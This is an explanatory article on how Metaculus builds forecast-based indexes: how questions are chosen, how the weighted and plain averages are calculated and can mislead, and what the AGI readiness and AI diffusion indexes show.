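# Metaculus Indexes: combining weighted forecasts into one tracked number

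## What a Metaculus Index is and how its questions are chosen

A Metaculus Index is a single number used to answer a broad question about the future, such as how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) in 2030. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects forecasts on a set of narrower, precisely worded questions instead of the broad one, and combines them into a figure between −100 and 100. An index is a type of composite indicator, a single number that combines several separate measures. It is unusual because it combines forecasts instead of measurements of past events.

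### Forecasting on Metaculus

The astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015, according to the *Metaculus* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Users state how likely they think an event is, and Metaculus scores them once the outcome is known. They don't buy or sell anything, unlike in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast.

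Questions need to be worded so that people can agree on the answer. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. People may disagree about whether a country has collapsed, but they can look up its score. Every question therefore has written criteria for how it will be resolved, which means officially settled as Yes, No or a number. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the text of the criteria as closely as they can.

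Some questions can't be resolved to an answer. If the facts remain unclear, the question resolves as Ambiguous. This happened to a question about whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, because there was no clear evidence either way. If the facts are clear but the question is faulty, the administrators cancel it, or "annul" it in Metaculus's terms. One faulty question asked how often people would search for the publishing platform Substack. It relied on Google Trends, whose values depend on the date range the user selects, but the author had not specified one. Forecasters get no score on ambiguous or annulled questions.

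For each question, Metaculus displays a community prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Because it is a median, it barely changes when a forecaster who is already above it goes from 60% to 99%.

### The gap between precise and important questions

The Freedom in the World example also shows a drawback of precise questions. Someone worried about the collapse of the United States will learn something from a forecast of its 2050 score, but probably not much. A country could keep a respectable score while its finances fell apart, or lose points for reasons that have little to do with collapse.

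Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus described this problem in *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a post about what the platform planned to build, dated 22 October 2024 on the EA Forum. His example was "Will the EU be thriving in 2030?" A forecasting question on such a topic, he wrote, is usually either too narrow to be useful or too loosely worded to forecast. He proposed combining several precise questions about the state of the world in a given year into one weighted metric. Because the questions and the arithmetic would both be public, readers could see where the number came from. At the time, indexes were one of many proposed experiments.

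Three months later the first index was live. In *Announcing Indexes*, published on 27 January 2025, Molly Hickman (2025) compared the question of whether the world will be ready for AGI with the question of how Alibaba's Qwen model will perform on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The second is easy to resolve but matters much less. The flagship index was on AGI readiness, and its questions came out of a workshop with people who work on AI. The following month, *The State of Metaculus*, an update posted by christian (2025), still described indexes as experimental.

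An index author, who may be one person or a group, chooses the component questions and gives each a weight and a direction. The weight determines how much a question counts relative to the others, and the direction determines whether a Yes pushes the index up or down. On a readiness index, for example, a Yes on a law that forces AI developers to accept outside audits would push the index up, while a Yes on the repeal of that law would push it down. While the questions are open, the index is calculated from forecasts, so the displayed value is roughly a forecast of where the index will stand once every component question has resolved.

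The only difficult parts of creating an index are choosing the questions and setting their weights. In its announcement, Metaculus credited two earlier methods for choosing questions, both much more demanding than an index requires.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

The first came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods. Most earlier research was about finding accurate forecasters and making them more accurate. FRI wanted to know which questions forecasters should spend their time on. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which Hickman co-wrote, tested an answer on the debate about risks from AI.

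The method starts from an "ultimate question", here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined this as a fall in world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question, then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by some nearer date, often 2030, and would change that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best candidate and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates. The events and their probabilities can be drawn as a tree.

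FRI staff rewrote the events as 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each was to resolve Yes, and what they would believe about extinction after a Yes and after a No.

From these estimates FRI calculated each question's value of information (VOI), the amount by which learning the answer should reduce uncertainty about the ultimate question, on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a later study with co-authors from FRI, write it as:

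VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability of the ultimate event and q is the probability that the smaller question resolves Yes. The probability of the ultimate event becomes p₁ after a Yes and p₀ after a No. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty: H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the odds are even. (FRI's own formula uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Averaged over the two answers, it gives the same quantity.)

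Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance. She thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and she will raise her forecast to 30% if it appears and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Her current uncertainty is H(0.10) = 0.469. It would rise to 0.881 if the sign appeared and fall to 0.286 if it didn't, so the question's VOI is 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.064. The highest possible VOI is 0.469, which would mean removing all her uncertainty. Dividing 0.064 by 0.469 gives 14%, the share of her uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. FRI used this percentage to compare questions across people who started from different beliefs.

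Suppose a far more dramatic sign would raise her forecast from 10% to 60% but has only a 1% chance of appearing. Asking about it would remove about 2.4% of her uncertainty on average, because she would learn a lot from a Yes but almost certainly won't get one. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to propose unlikely, dramatic events like this.

The researchers compared 13 of their tree questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). These results are suggestive, but only eight people supplied the ratings, and the top-scoring 2030 question ranked first partly because of one outlier. The absolute scores were also low. The best tree question, about AI causing deaths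 on a large scale and governments responding badly, removed 6.34% of the raters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

The project was also slow, running from May 2022 to October 2023, and McCaslin and colleagues named the labour it took as a primary limitation. They thought language models might reduce that labour. Dai and colleagues have since tested a similar idea. They had eight AI models propose informative smaller questions for 293 questions on a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved around the time each proposed question was settled. The strongest models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a random-timing baseline. But scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.90), so newer models may well do better.

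### Issue decomposition

The second source, issue decomposition, requires no such measurement. Cultivate Labs, a company that builds forecasting tools, developed it from analytic techniques used in the US intelligence community, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative applies it on its public forecasting site. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the method as combining scenario planning, which helps people think through complicated futures but rarely helps them decide which to prepare for, with probabilistic forecasting, which gives odds but is less accurate for more distant events.

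An analyst starts with a strategic issue and identifies its drivers, the factors that directly influence which way it goes. The analyst may split a large driver into sub-drivers. The next step is to choose signals, which are specific events or metrics that show how a driver is trending, and these become the forecasting questions. In a hypothetical example about China's progress in AI, one driver might be access to computing power, a sub-driver might be the output of Chinese chip factories, and a signal might be whether a named company ships a given number of chips by a given date.

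After the forecasts come in, the analyst goes back up the structure and combines them into a view of the whole issue. The RAND Forecasting Initiative calls this step recomposition. Experts and managers help judge how the separate forecasts bear on one another. An index was already one possible product of this method, along with a dashboard or a written report.

### What indexes keep and what they drop

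Indexes choose questions for how much their answers would reveal about something larger, an idea taken from conditional trees. They also borrow from issue decomposition the practice of breaking an issue into precise questions and then combining these into a summary. They leave out most of the formal steps. An index author does not have to chart drivers, nobody has to give conditional forecasts, and the larger question can stay undefined. Metaculus allows an author to base weights on a metric such as value of information but does not require it; the weights can be "completely 'vibes-based'".

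An index is faster to build than a conditional tree. A group can settle on questions and weights in a workshop, whereas FRI needed two dozen interviews, a team of question writers and a further panel of forecasters. An index can also cover topics that a conditional tree can't. FRI could calculate VOI because extinction is defined precisely enough for people to assign it a probability. "Readiness" and "thriving" have no such definition, and writing one would bring back the narrowness that indexes are meant to avoid.

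An index has no check on its weights. Its author decides that one question should count twice as much as another, whereas a question in a conditional tree has twice the VOI of another if raters estimate that it removes twice as much uncertainty. The component questions will resolve, but readiness itself never will, so no later event can show that the weights were wrong.

An index can also count the same reason twice if two of its questions tend to come out the same way because of it. FRI asked its superforecasters about combinations of answers partly to detect such overlap. Participants in the AGI readiness workshop also argued about it, but index authors aren't required to measure it.

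Not every index should adopt VOI weights, because VOI measures how much there is to learn from an answer, while an index is meant to describe how things stand. If forecasters become 98% sure that a major safety law will pass, there is little left to learn from the answer and the question's VOI falls towards zero, yet the law may be a large part of what makes the world ready. Weighting by VOI alone would nearly remove it from the index. FRI's figures also depend on judgement, since they come from eight people guessing how they would revise their beliefs about the year 2100. An author's weights are cruder, but anyone can look at them and object, which Hickman said she hoped readers would do.

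Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions from the FRI study, is an example of the stricter approach. It contains the extinction question, four of its most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs. A conditional pair asks for the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. Once it is known whether the other event happened, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not come about. Readers can see how much each indicator would change the extinction forecast, but they don't get a single number for the whole topic.

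### The indexes on the site

Most groups of related questions on Metaculus have no combined number. For example, Metaculus lists the Taiwan Tinderbox (51 questions) and the Nuclear Risk Horizons Project (62 questions), which cover armed conflict, as question series rather than indexes. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes. The AGI 2030 Readiness Index has eight questions and concerns whether forecasters expect the world to be prepared for AGI if it arrives in 2030. The AI Diffusion Index uses 21 questions to track how quickly society will take up advances in AI through 2030. The U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which Metaculus introduced on 11 September 2025, is the largest, with 40 questions on whether American democracy will erode. The January 2025 announcement mentioned two other indexes in preparation, one on AI for the public good and one on China's AI capabilities, but neither was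 listed under those names in July 2026.

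## How the number is calculated and what its movements mean

Metaculus has published two designs for an index. The AGI Readiness Index uses a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100. The U.S. Democracy Threat Index uses a plain average of probabilities, from 0 to 100%.

### The weighted average

In its announcement, Metaculus described the first design only in words, as the weighted average of the component questions. Neither its FAQ nor the readme file for Metaculus' open-source code adds a formula. For yes/no questions, the simplest one that fits the description is:

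I = 100 × Σ w(2p − 1) / Σ|w|

This formula is a reconstruction, and the site's calculation may differ in details. p is the community prediction as a fraction, so 60% is 0.6. The weight w is negative if a Yes lowers the index, |w| is the weight without its sign, and Σ means adding up over all the questions. The term 2p − 1 is −1 for a certain No, 0 for even odds and 1 for a certain Yes. Dividing by the sum of |w| keeps the index between −100 and 100 however many questions it has.

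Take an invented readiness index with three questions:

| Component question | Weight | Probability | 2p − 1 | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law requires outside audits of AI developers | 3 | 60% | 0.2 | +10.0 |
| A public agency hires 200 AI auditors | 2 | 30% | −0.4 | −13.3 |
| A leading developer closes its safety team | −1 | 80% | 0.6 | −10.0 |

The index stands at about −13. If the law's probability rises to 80%, its contribution grows from 10 points to 30 and the index rises to about +7. The same 20-percentage-point rise in probability would add only 13 points on the second question, and would subtract 7 on the third.

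### The plain average

The value of the second design, as Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) describes it, is the average probability across all the questions, of which there were then 39. This design needs no directions because every Yes counts as a threat. With n questions, the formula is:

T = 100 × Σp / n

If every question in a weighted index had the same positive weight, the index would equal 2T − 100, where T is the average probability in percent. An average of 40% would give an index of −20.

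The plain average is easier to interpret. A value of 40% means that forecasters expect about 16 of the 39 listed events to happen. Because it is written as a percentage, it can be mistaken for a 40% chance of democracy failing.

### Numeric questions

Both formulas assume yes/no questions. On a numeric question, forecasters give a probability distribution over a range of values, and Metaculus has not documented how an index would use it. At least two methods are plausible. For example, if a question has a range of 0 to 100, the median forecast is 40, and forecasters see a 30% chance of a result above 50, an index author could set p to the chance of passing 50, which is 0.3, or to the median's position in the range, which is 0.4. The value of 2p − 1 would be −0.4 with the first method and −0.2 with the second. Anyone checking an index with numeric questions would need to know which method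 it uses.

### Why the value is a forecast

When a question resolves, its probability becomes 0 or 1. Once every question has resolved, the formula gives the final index. Until then, it gives the expected final index, which is the average of the possible final values, weighted by their probabilities.

The three-question index's value of −13 is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The index can only finish at −100, −67, −33, 0, 33, 67 or 100. If the questions are independent, the most likely result is 0, with a 36% chance, and −100 has a 22% chance.

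If the probabilities are sound, this average is correct whether or not the questions are related, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Correlation affects how far the final index is likely to land from the forecast. For example, an index with eight equally weighted questions, all at 50%, stands at 0. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the final value (its typical distance from the average) is about 35 points. A modest correlation of 0.3 between every pair raises it to about 62. If the questions must all resolve the same way, the index will finish at −100 or 100, and the standard deviation is 100.

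The displayed number is 0 in all of these cases. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* shows the current value, the change over the past week, and the component questions with their weights, but readers can't determine from these how wide the spread is.

The index may not reflect any forecaster's overall view, because Metaculus takes the median on each question separately. If three forecasters each give 90% to a different one of three questions and 10% to the other two, the median on every question is 10%. A plain average of those medians is also 10%, but each forecaster's own average is about 37%. Real disagreements are rarely this neat, but an index could still understate or overstate what its forecasters expect overall.

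### Movements without news

A rise in the readiness index often means that forecasters think things are looking better for 2030 than they did before, which is how Hickman described it. But the index can also move when no forecaster has changed their mind.

An index can move because forecasts drop out. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, or six months on a five-year question, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. This keeps stale opinions out of the community prediction, but it also changes whose opinions are included. In an example from the FAQ, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%. When the 60% forecast is withdrawn, the community prediction falls from 60% to 50%. The same drop on the audit law question in the invented index would lower the index by 10 points, from −13 to −23.

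Changes to the list of questions have a similar effect. Adding a fourth question with a weight of 2 and a probability of 10% would take the invented index from −13 to −30. If Metaculus annulled the question about the safety team and simply left it out of the sum, the index would rise to −4. (The announcement doesn't cover annulled questions, so this treatment is a guess.)

The passage of time also matters, because many component questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening within a year and a constant hazard, meaning that it is equally likely to happen at any time if it hasn't happened yet. The chance that it doesn't happen during the year is 0.6, so the chance that it doesn't happen during the first six months is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.775. If those six months pass without the event, the chance that it will happen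 in the remaining six months is about 23%.

A plain average of such questions would fall from 40% to 23%, and a weighted index in which every Yes counts as good would fall from −20 to −55. Both are correct forecasts of the final value. But the chance of the event in any given month has not changed, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first fall that the world has become safer, or from the second that it has become less prepared.

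This drift should matter less in a large index. With 40 such questions, about nine of the events should happen in the first six months, and those questions jump to 100%. The other 31 slide to 23%, and the average stays at 40%. So if a large index slides steadily, fewer events are happening than forecasters expected. In a small index, or one made up of rare events, long slides with an occasional jump are normal. Questions about a value on a fixed date, such as a score in an annual report, don't have this built-in drift.

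### Good news that hides bad news

Any average lets a good result make up for a bad one. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats whether to allow this as one of the main choices in designing a composite indicator. It notes that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, but in an average they set how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. In the invented index, a 15-point rise in the chance of hiring auditors exactly cancels a 10-point fall in the chance of an audit law. An index author who only meant that the law mattered somewhat more has accepted that trade, perhaps without noticing.

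Letting a rise in one question offset a fall in the other makes little sense if both things are indispensable. An audit law achieves nothing without auditors, and auditors can't do much if developers may turn them away. An equally weighted index of just these two questions is at 0 whether both are at 50% or one is at 90% and the other at 10%. But if the questions are independent, the chance of getting both is 25% in the first case and only 9% in the second.

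The OECD handbook suggests a geometric average where designers want high values to offset low ones less. This average multiplies the values and takes a root, which gives 50% in the first case and 30% in the second. For goals that cannot substitute for each other at all, the handbook recommends methods that rank countries by comparing them on each indicator. These methods are hard to apply to an index about a single world in 2030. Metaculus displays the component questions, so a simpler remedy is to read them along with the total.

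A plain average can also hide a growing risk of a rare but severe event. If the chance of a cancelled election tripled from 1% to 3%, an average of 39 questions would rise by 0.05 points, the same as if the chance of some minor event rose from 50% to 52%.

### How much the weights matter

The same changes in forecasts can make an index rise or fall, depending on how its questions are weighted. Suppose the chance of an audit law goes from 40% to 60% over a month while the chance of hiring auditors drops from 60% to 30%. An index of these two questions rises from −7 to 0 if the law counts double, but falls from 0 to −10 if they count equally.

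The OECD handbook therefore advises designers to recalculate a composite indicator with other plausible weights, leave out each indicator in turn, and publish the resulting range. The invented three-question index comes to −27 with equal weights. Leaving out the law question gives −47, the auditors question 0, and the safety team question −4. The index is never positive, so "more bad than good" holds up fairly well, but whether the published figure is −13 or −20 matters little.

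A question's influence on the index may also differ from what the index's author intended. Suppose one question has a weight of 3 and three others have a weight of 1 each. If those three always resolve the same way, they act as a single question with the same weight as the first. According to *Ratings and Rankings*, a study of composite indicators, correlations between components usually prevent developers from giving each one its stated importance, whatever weights they choose.

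But a high correlation doesn't prove that a question is redundant. The handbook's example is an index of how ready countries were for online business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two shares could measure the same thing, or they could measure separate steps that firms tend to take together. Designers have to decide which by thinking about the subject.

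### No outcome tests the weights

Forecasters have good reason to be honest about the component questions. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform scores each question using the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points if she enters 80%, but only about 22 if she exaggerates and enters 90%.

Nobody gets a score for the index or its weights. Metaculus also weights questions in tournaments, often because some of them are highly correlated, but those weights determine how much a question counts towards a forecaster's ranking. The final value of an index shows whether the forecasts were good, but not whether the weights were. An author could put nearly all the weight on a trivial question, and forecasters could still predict the result perfectly.

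Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that good predictions usually don't require exact weights, which makes this less worrying. He compared ways of combining the same information, such as test scores and college grades, to predict outcomes that researchers could later check. Adding up the standardised variables with equal weights predicted better than human judges in all five comparisons. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges on average, as long as each weight had the correct sign, positive or negative.

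Equal weights also did better than regression, which estimates the best weights from past data, in two of the three data sets where Dawes reported how well the estimated weights worked on new cases. In one of these two, the task was to predict how professors would rate 111 graduate students. Equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for regression and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgement, although the committee's figure is based on only 23 students. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells an example with an even cruder formula, the rate at which couples made love minus the rate at which they argued. The sign of the result correctly sorted 40 of 42 couples into happy and unhappy.

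The explanation is partly mathematical. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. Dawes argued that people are good at picking relevant variables but bad at combining them in their heads, so most of the benefit comes from choosing sensible variables and adding them up.

He extended the argument to outcomes that nobody can measure, and an index on readiness tracks an outcome of this kind. His example was "professional self-actualization", which an admissions committee might want to predict without being able to define it. He thought that a committee confident about which variables predicted it should still add them up. That seems reasonable, but it is an extrapolation, since all his evidence came from measurable outcomes.

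Dawes also described a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Officials could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders, so two researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the old one on all three counts, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. The city adopted it. Identifying the three aims and having ballistics experts rate each bullet on them settled the dispute.

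This protects an index less than it protected Dawes's examples. His correlations describe how well a formula ranks many people, and a few misplaced students barely affect them. An index has one subject, and readers care about its level and its latest movement. Two versions with different weights might agree over most of a decade and still disagree this month, as the two audit indexes did. Dawes's results also depend on knowing whether each input should raise or lower the score, which is harder for AI than for exam grades. More reported AI accidents, for instance, could mean systems are more dangerous or reporting has improved.

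The OECD handbook calls all weights value judgements and accepts a composite indicator with subjective weights if the process is transparent. Metaculus meets that condition well. The handbook is much stricter about definitions, warning that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured." Metaculus allows an index to leave its larger question undefined, and so to lack the clear definition that the handbook treats as most important.

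The handbook's advice on choosing between the two designs depends on the number of questions. For the readiness index, Metaculus gave each workshop participant ten points to divide among the questions. The handbook calls this budget allocation and recommends it for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to compare more than that at once. Eight questions are within that limit, but with 39, equal weights are easier to defend. Equal weights still give more influence to topics with more questions. If an author writes ten questions about elections and four about the courts, elections count two and a half times as much.

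## The two indexes on AI: readiness and diffusion

The AGI 2030 Readiness Index began at a workshop that Metaculus ran in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. Metaculus asked each participant to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and to pick three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. The participants debated one another's questions, worded them more precisely and cut the list to eight.

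According to Hickman, the participants disagreed about what readiness meant, which questions overlapped, and which answers were already too obvious to be worth asking an oracle for. Finally, each participant divided ten points among the questions, and two questions tied for first. One was about legislation that would make AI developers comply with their responsible scaling policies (their own written rules on what safeguards more dangerous models need), submit to third-party audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

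### The other questions and their forecasts

Metaculus labels at least two more questions as part of the index. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate* asks whether each frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) will be doing safety research with at least one other on 1 January 2030. Another question, sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), is about tests for dangerous capabilities, and a Yes presumably lowers the index.

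When the index launched, Metaculus was still finalising a question about a global treaty for sharing the benefits of AI. The published question asks about a "global-level mechanism", which need not be a treaty. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) probably also belongs to the index. It asks how many experts on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will consider the techniques of the time sufficient, and it has the same opening and closing dates as sandman's question. A seventh question might be Metaculus' *Will all frontier labs dedicate at least 10% of compute to alignment/safety*, which appeared a month after the workshop, but that is a guess.

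| Question | Forecasts in 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier lab does safety research with another lab | 16% (June), 7% (November) | 11% |
| A frontier model comes out in 2029 without outside evaluation | 51% (June), 60% (October) | 75% |
| A global mechanism shares AI's benefits before 2030 | 0.5% (October) | 3% |
| Share of alignment experts who call techniques sufficient in 2029 | 24% (January), 31% (July), 41% (September), 36% (October) | 20% |

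Metaculus made up the data in its announcement's chart to illustrate the format, so the chart doesn't show the index's actual value. But the forecasts in the table limit what that value could be. With equal weights, and with the alignment figure read as a position between 0 and 100%, these four questions averaged about −71 in June 2026. For the whole index to be positive, the other four would have had to average above +71, which would take roughly an 85% chance of the good outcome on each. If the two joint winners counted double, about 74% would be enough. So the index was probably below zero. It had probably also fallen, because with equal weights, the changes in the evaluation, collaboration and alignment forecasts since mid-2025 would have lowered it by about 10 points.

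An index can be very negative even if forecasters expect most labs to behave well, because a single lab working alone is enough for a No on collaboration, and a single unevaluated model is enough for a Yes on sandman's question. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected six frontier labs at the end of the year. If each has a 70% chance of collaborating, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, which is close to the actual forecast. Similarly, the chance of at least one unevaluated release is 75% if each of the six labs has about a 79% chance of having all its models evaluated. Labs aren't really independent, because collaboration takes at least two, but the wording of the questions clearly accounts for much of the negative value.

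The collaboration forecast fell from 16% to 7% between June and November 2025. Over the same months, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), about a commitment to constrain AI capabilities before 2026, fell from 10% to 0.5%. Much of that second drop probably came from the approaching deadline. The collaboration question is about a single day in 2030, so the passage of time doesn't lower its forecast in the same way. The collaboration forecast fell either because forecasters changed their minds or because different people were forecasting.

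### Two forecasts over time

In October 2025 the 33 forecasters on the benefits question were almost sure it would resolve No. AABoyles's *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), about a more modest idea, a voluntary promise to share extreme profits, had already resolved No that February. By June 2026 the benefits forecast had risen to 3%, with 49 forecasters. Forecasters also had doubts about existing institutions. On Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*, 14 forecasters gave that international body a 33% chance of being active in 2031.

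A sixfold rise, from 0.5% to 3%, would add only 0.6 points to an equally weighted index, so in practice the question works as a fixed penalty of about 12 points. By the workshop's own standard, it looks like a wasted oracle question. It could still belong in the index, since having no plan for sharing AI's benefits may be part of being unready.

The alignment forecast moved much further. It started at 24% with 14 forecasters in January 2025 and was at 30% with 25 forecasters that March. It peaked at 41% in September and was at 20% the following June. With equal weights, the drop from 41% to 20% would lower the index by about 5 points.

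It would be easy to read this as a wave of optimism about alignment followed by a collapse, but the evidence for that is weak. The number of forecasters went from 35 to 37 between the peak and June 2026. Since forecasts on a five-year question lapse after six months by default, fewer than 37 people may have had a current forecast, and they may not have been the same people as in September. The forecasters were also very uncertain. In July 2025, Metaculus showed even odds that the result would fall between 15.8% and 51.5%, a range that includes both the later peak and the later low. NMorrison's *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (2023), a question about alignment with more than 200 forecasters, stood at 1% in September 2025, and Metaculus still showed 1% in June 2026. (A forecast that low has little room to fall, so this is only a weak comparison.)

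### Would the new AI laws count?

Since the workshop, US states have passed several laws relevant to the joint-first question about legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI regulations*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as quite similar to the California law, except that it requires a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours.

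Both laws deal with safety policies and transparency, but neither requires outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called it the first state law to require such audits.

Whether this is enough for a Yes depends on the question's exact terms. Illinois may be enough well before 2030 if one US state's law can satisfy the question, but none of the three counts if the law has to be national. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that the US would require safety checks for AI models at the federal level before 20 January 2029, up from 25% the previous October.

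A question could also resolve Yes without much readiness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would make developers submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, for evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. Audits could have the same weakness, yet an index would rise as soon as forecasters expected an audit law to pass.

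An audit law wouldn't settle sandman's question either. A developer could pass its annual audit and then release a model that no outsider had tested, unless the law required such tests. The new laws don't seem to have reassured forecasters, who raised the chance of an unevaluated release from 51% to 75% in the year California and New York passed theirs. Forecasters also didn't expect much voluntary restraint. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) put the chance of a safety pause in large training runs before 2026 at 2.5%.

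The question about a public list of incidents has a different problem, since such lists already exist. Globaia's timeline of AI incidents draws on three of them. One, the AI Incident Database, recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. If any public list were enough, the answer would have been known before the workshop met, so the criteria presumably require something more, such as an official list. The California law doesn't obviously provide one, because developers send their reports to a state office instead of publishing them.

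### The missing assumption about 2030

The workshop's prompt was to assume that AGI arrives in 2030, but the resulting questions are about what will happen by 2030 whether or not AGI is close. This matters because a world close to AGI would probably look different from one where progress had stalled. For example, governments might be more alarmed if AGI were close, and more willing to pass laws.

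Suppose forecasters think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030. They give an audit law a 60% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Their overall forecast for the law will be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. But the index is supposed to show how prepared the world would be if AGI came in 2030, so it should use 60%. The overall forecast could also be too high, if a race to build AGI made labs less willing to cooperate.

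Metaculus could fix this with conditional pairs, like those in its series on extinction risk. But forecasters would then have to answer two questions instead of one, and the readiness questions already have few forecasters.

### The AI Diffusion Index

A rise in the 21-question AI Diffusion Index isn't necessarily good news, because fast adoption, unlike readiness, isn't good or bad in itself. Questions on this theme are credited to the "AI Diffusion community", and several opened on 14 July 2025.

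Many of the questions are about quantities. In June 2026, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of businesses are using AI* estimated that 63.5% of businesses would use AI in five or more functions in 2029. One commenter expected software companies to build AI into everything, making most of it invisible. That would complicate the question, because businesses might not report using AI they hadn't noticed. In August 2025, five forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the total US public spending on AI-related contracts* (2025) estimated that this spending would be $78.2 billion in 2029.

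An index has to convert a forecast like $78.2 billion to a common scale, here −100 to 100. If the author scores the forecast by its position in a range from zero to $200 billion, it gets −22. If the range stops at $100 billion, the same forecast gets +56. The author's choice of range therefore determines what counts as fast adoption, and it can matter more than the question's weight.

Metaculus annulled a community question about revenue from generative AI in 2029, *What percentage of companies will report that at least 11%* (2025), before it was due to resolve in 2030. The reason may have been that it relied on someone publishing a survey in 2029 with exactly that 11% threshold. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) has a similar weakness. It depends on leaders calling their company's use of AI "mature", and what they mean by that could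 change a great deal by 2029. In October 2025, the estimate from three forecasters was 75.4%.

### What thin participation does

With three forecasters, the community prediction is roughly the middle person's forecast, though recent forecasts get extra weight. If that person leaves or changes their forecast, the prediction can jump.

If people's opinions on a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the median of three people picked at random will typically be about 13 points from the median of everyone. The typical error falls to about 11 points with five people and about 3.5 with 50.

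Combining many questions reduces the error only if the errors differ from question to question. Suppose an equally weighted index has 21 yes/no questions with five forecasters each. If each question attracted different people, the typical error would be about 5 points on the scale from −100 to 100. If the same five people answered every question, and each was consistently bullish or bearish about AI, the errors would not cancel and the typical error would be about 21 points. The second case is probably more realistic for the diffusion questions, since someone who forecasts one of them is likely to forecast others.

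People who choose to forecast on AI aren't a random sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that most participants in one forecasting exercise had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A larger crowd of the same kind of people would make an index steadier but wouldn't remove any bias they share.

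The readiness questions had more forecasters, with 37 to 63 each in June 2026. That is still fewer than the 85 Metaculus counted on the question of whether human mind uploading will exist five years after AGI.

### The unlisted indexes and the measured alternative

Metaculus announced two indexes that it had not listed by July 2026. It planned one on AI for the public good with a group called AI Palace, and one on China's AI capabilities with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The AI Diffusion Index doesn't match either plan in its subject or in who is credited for it.

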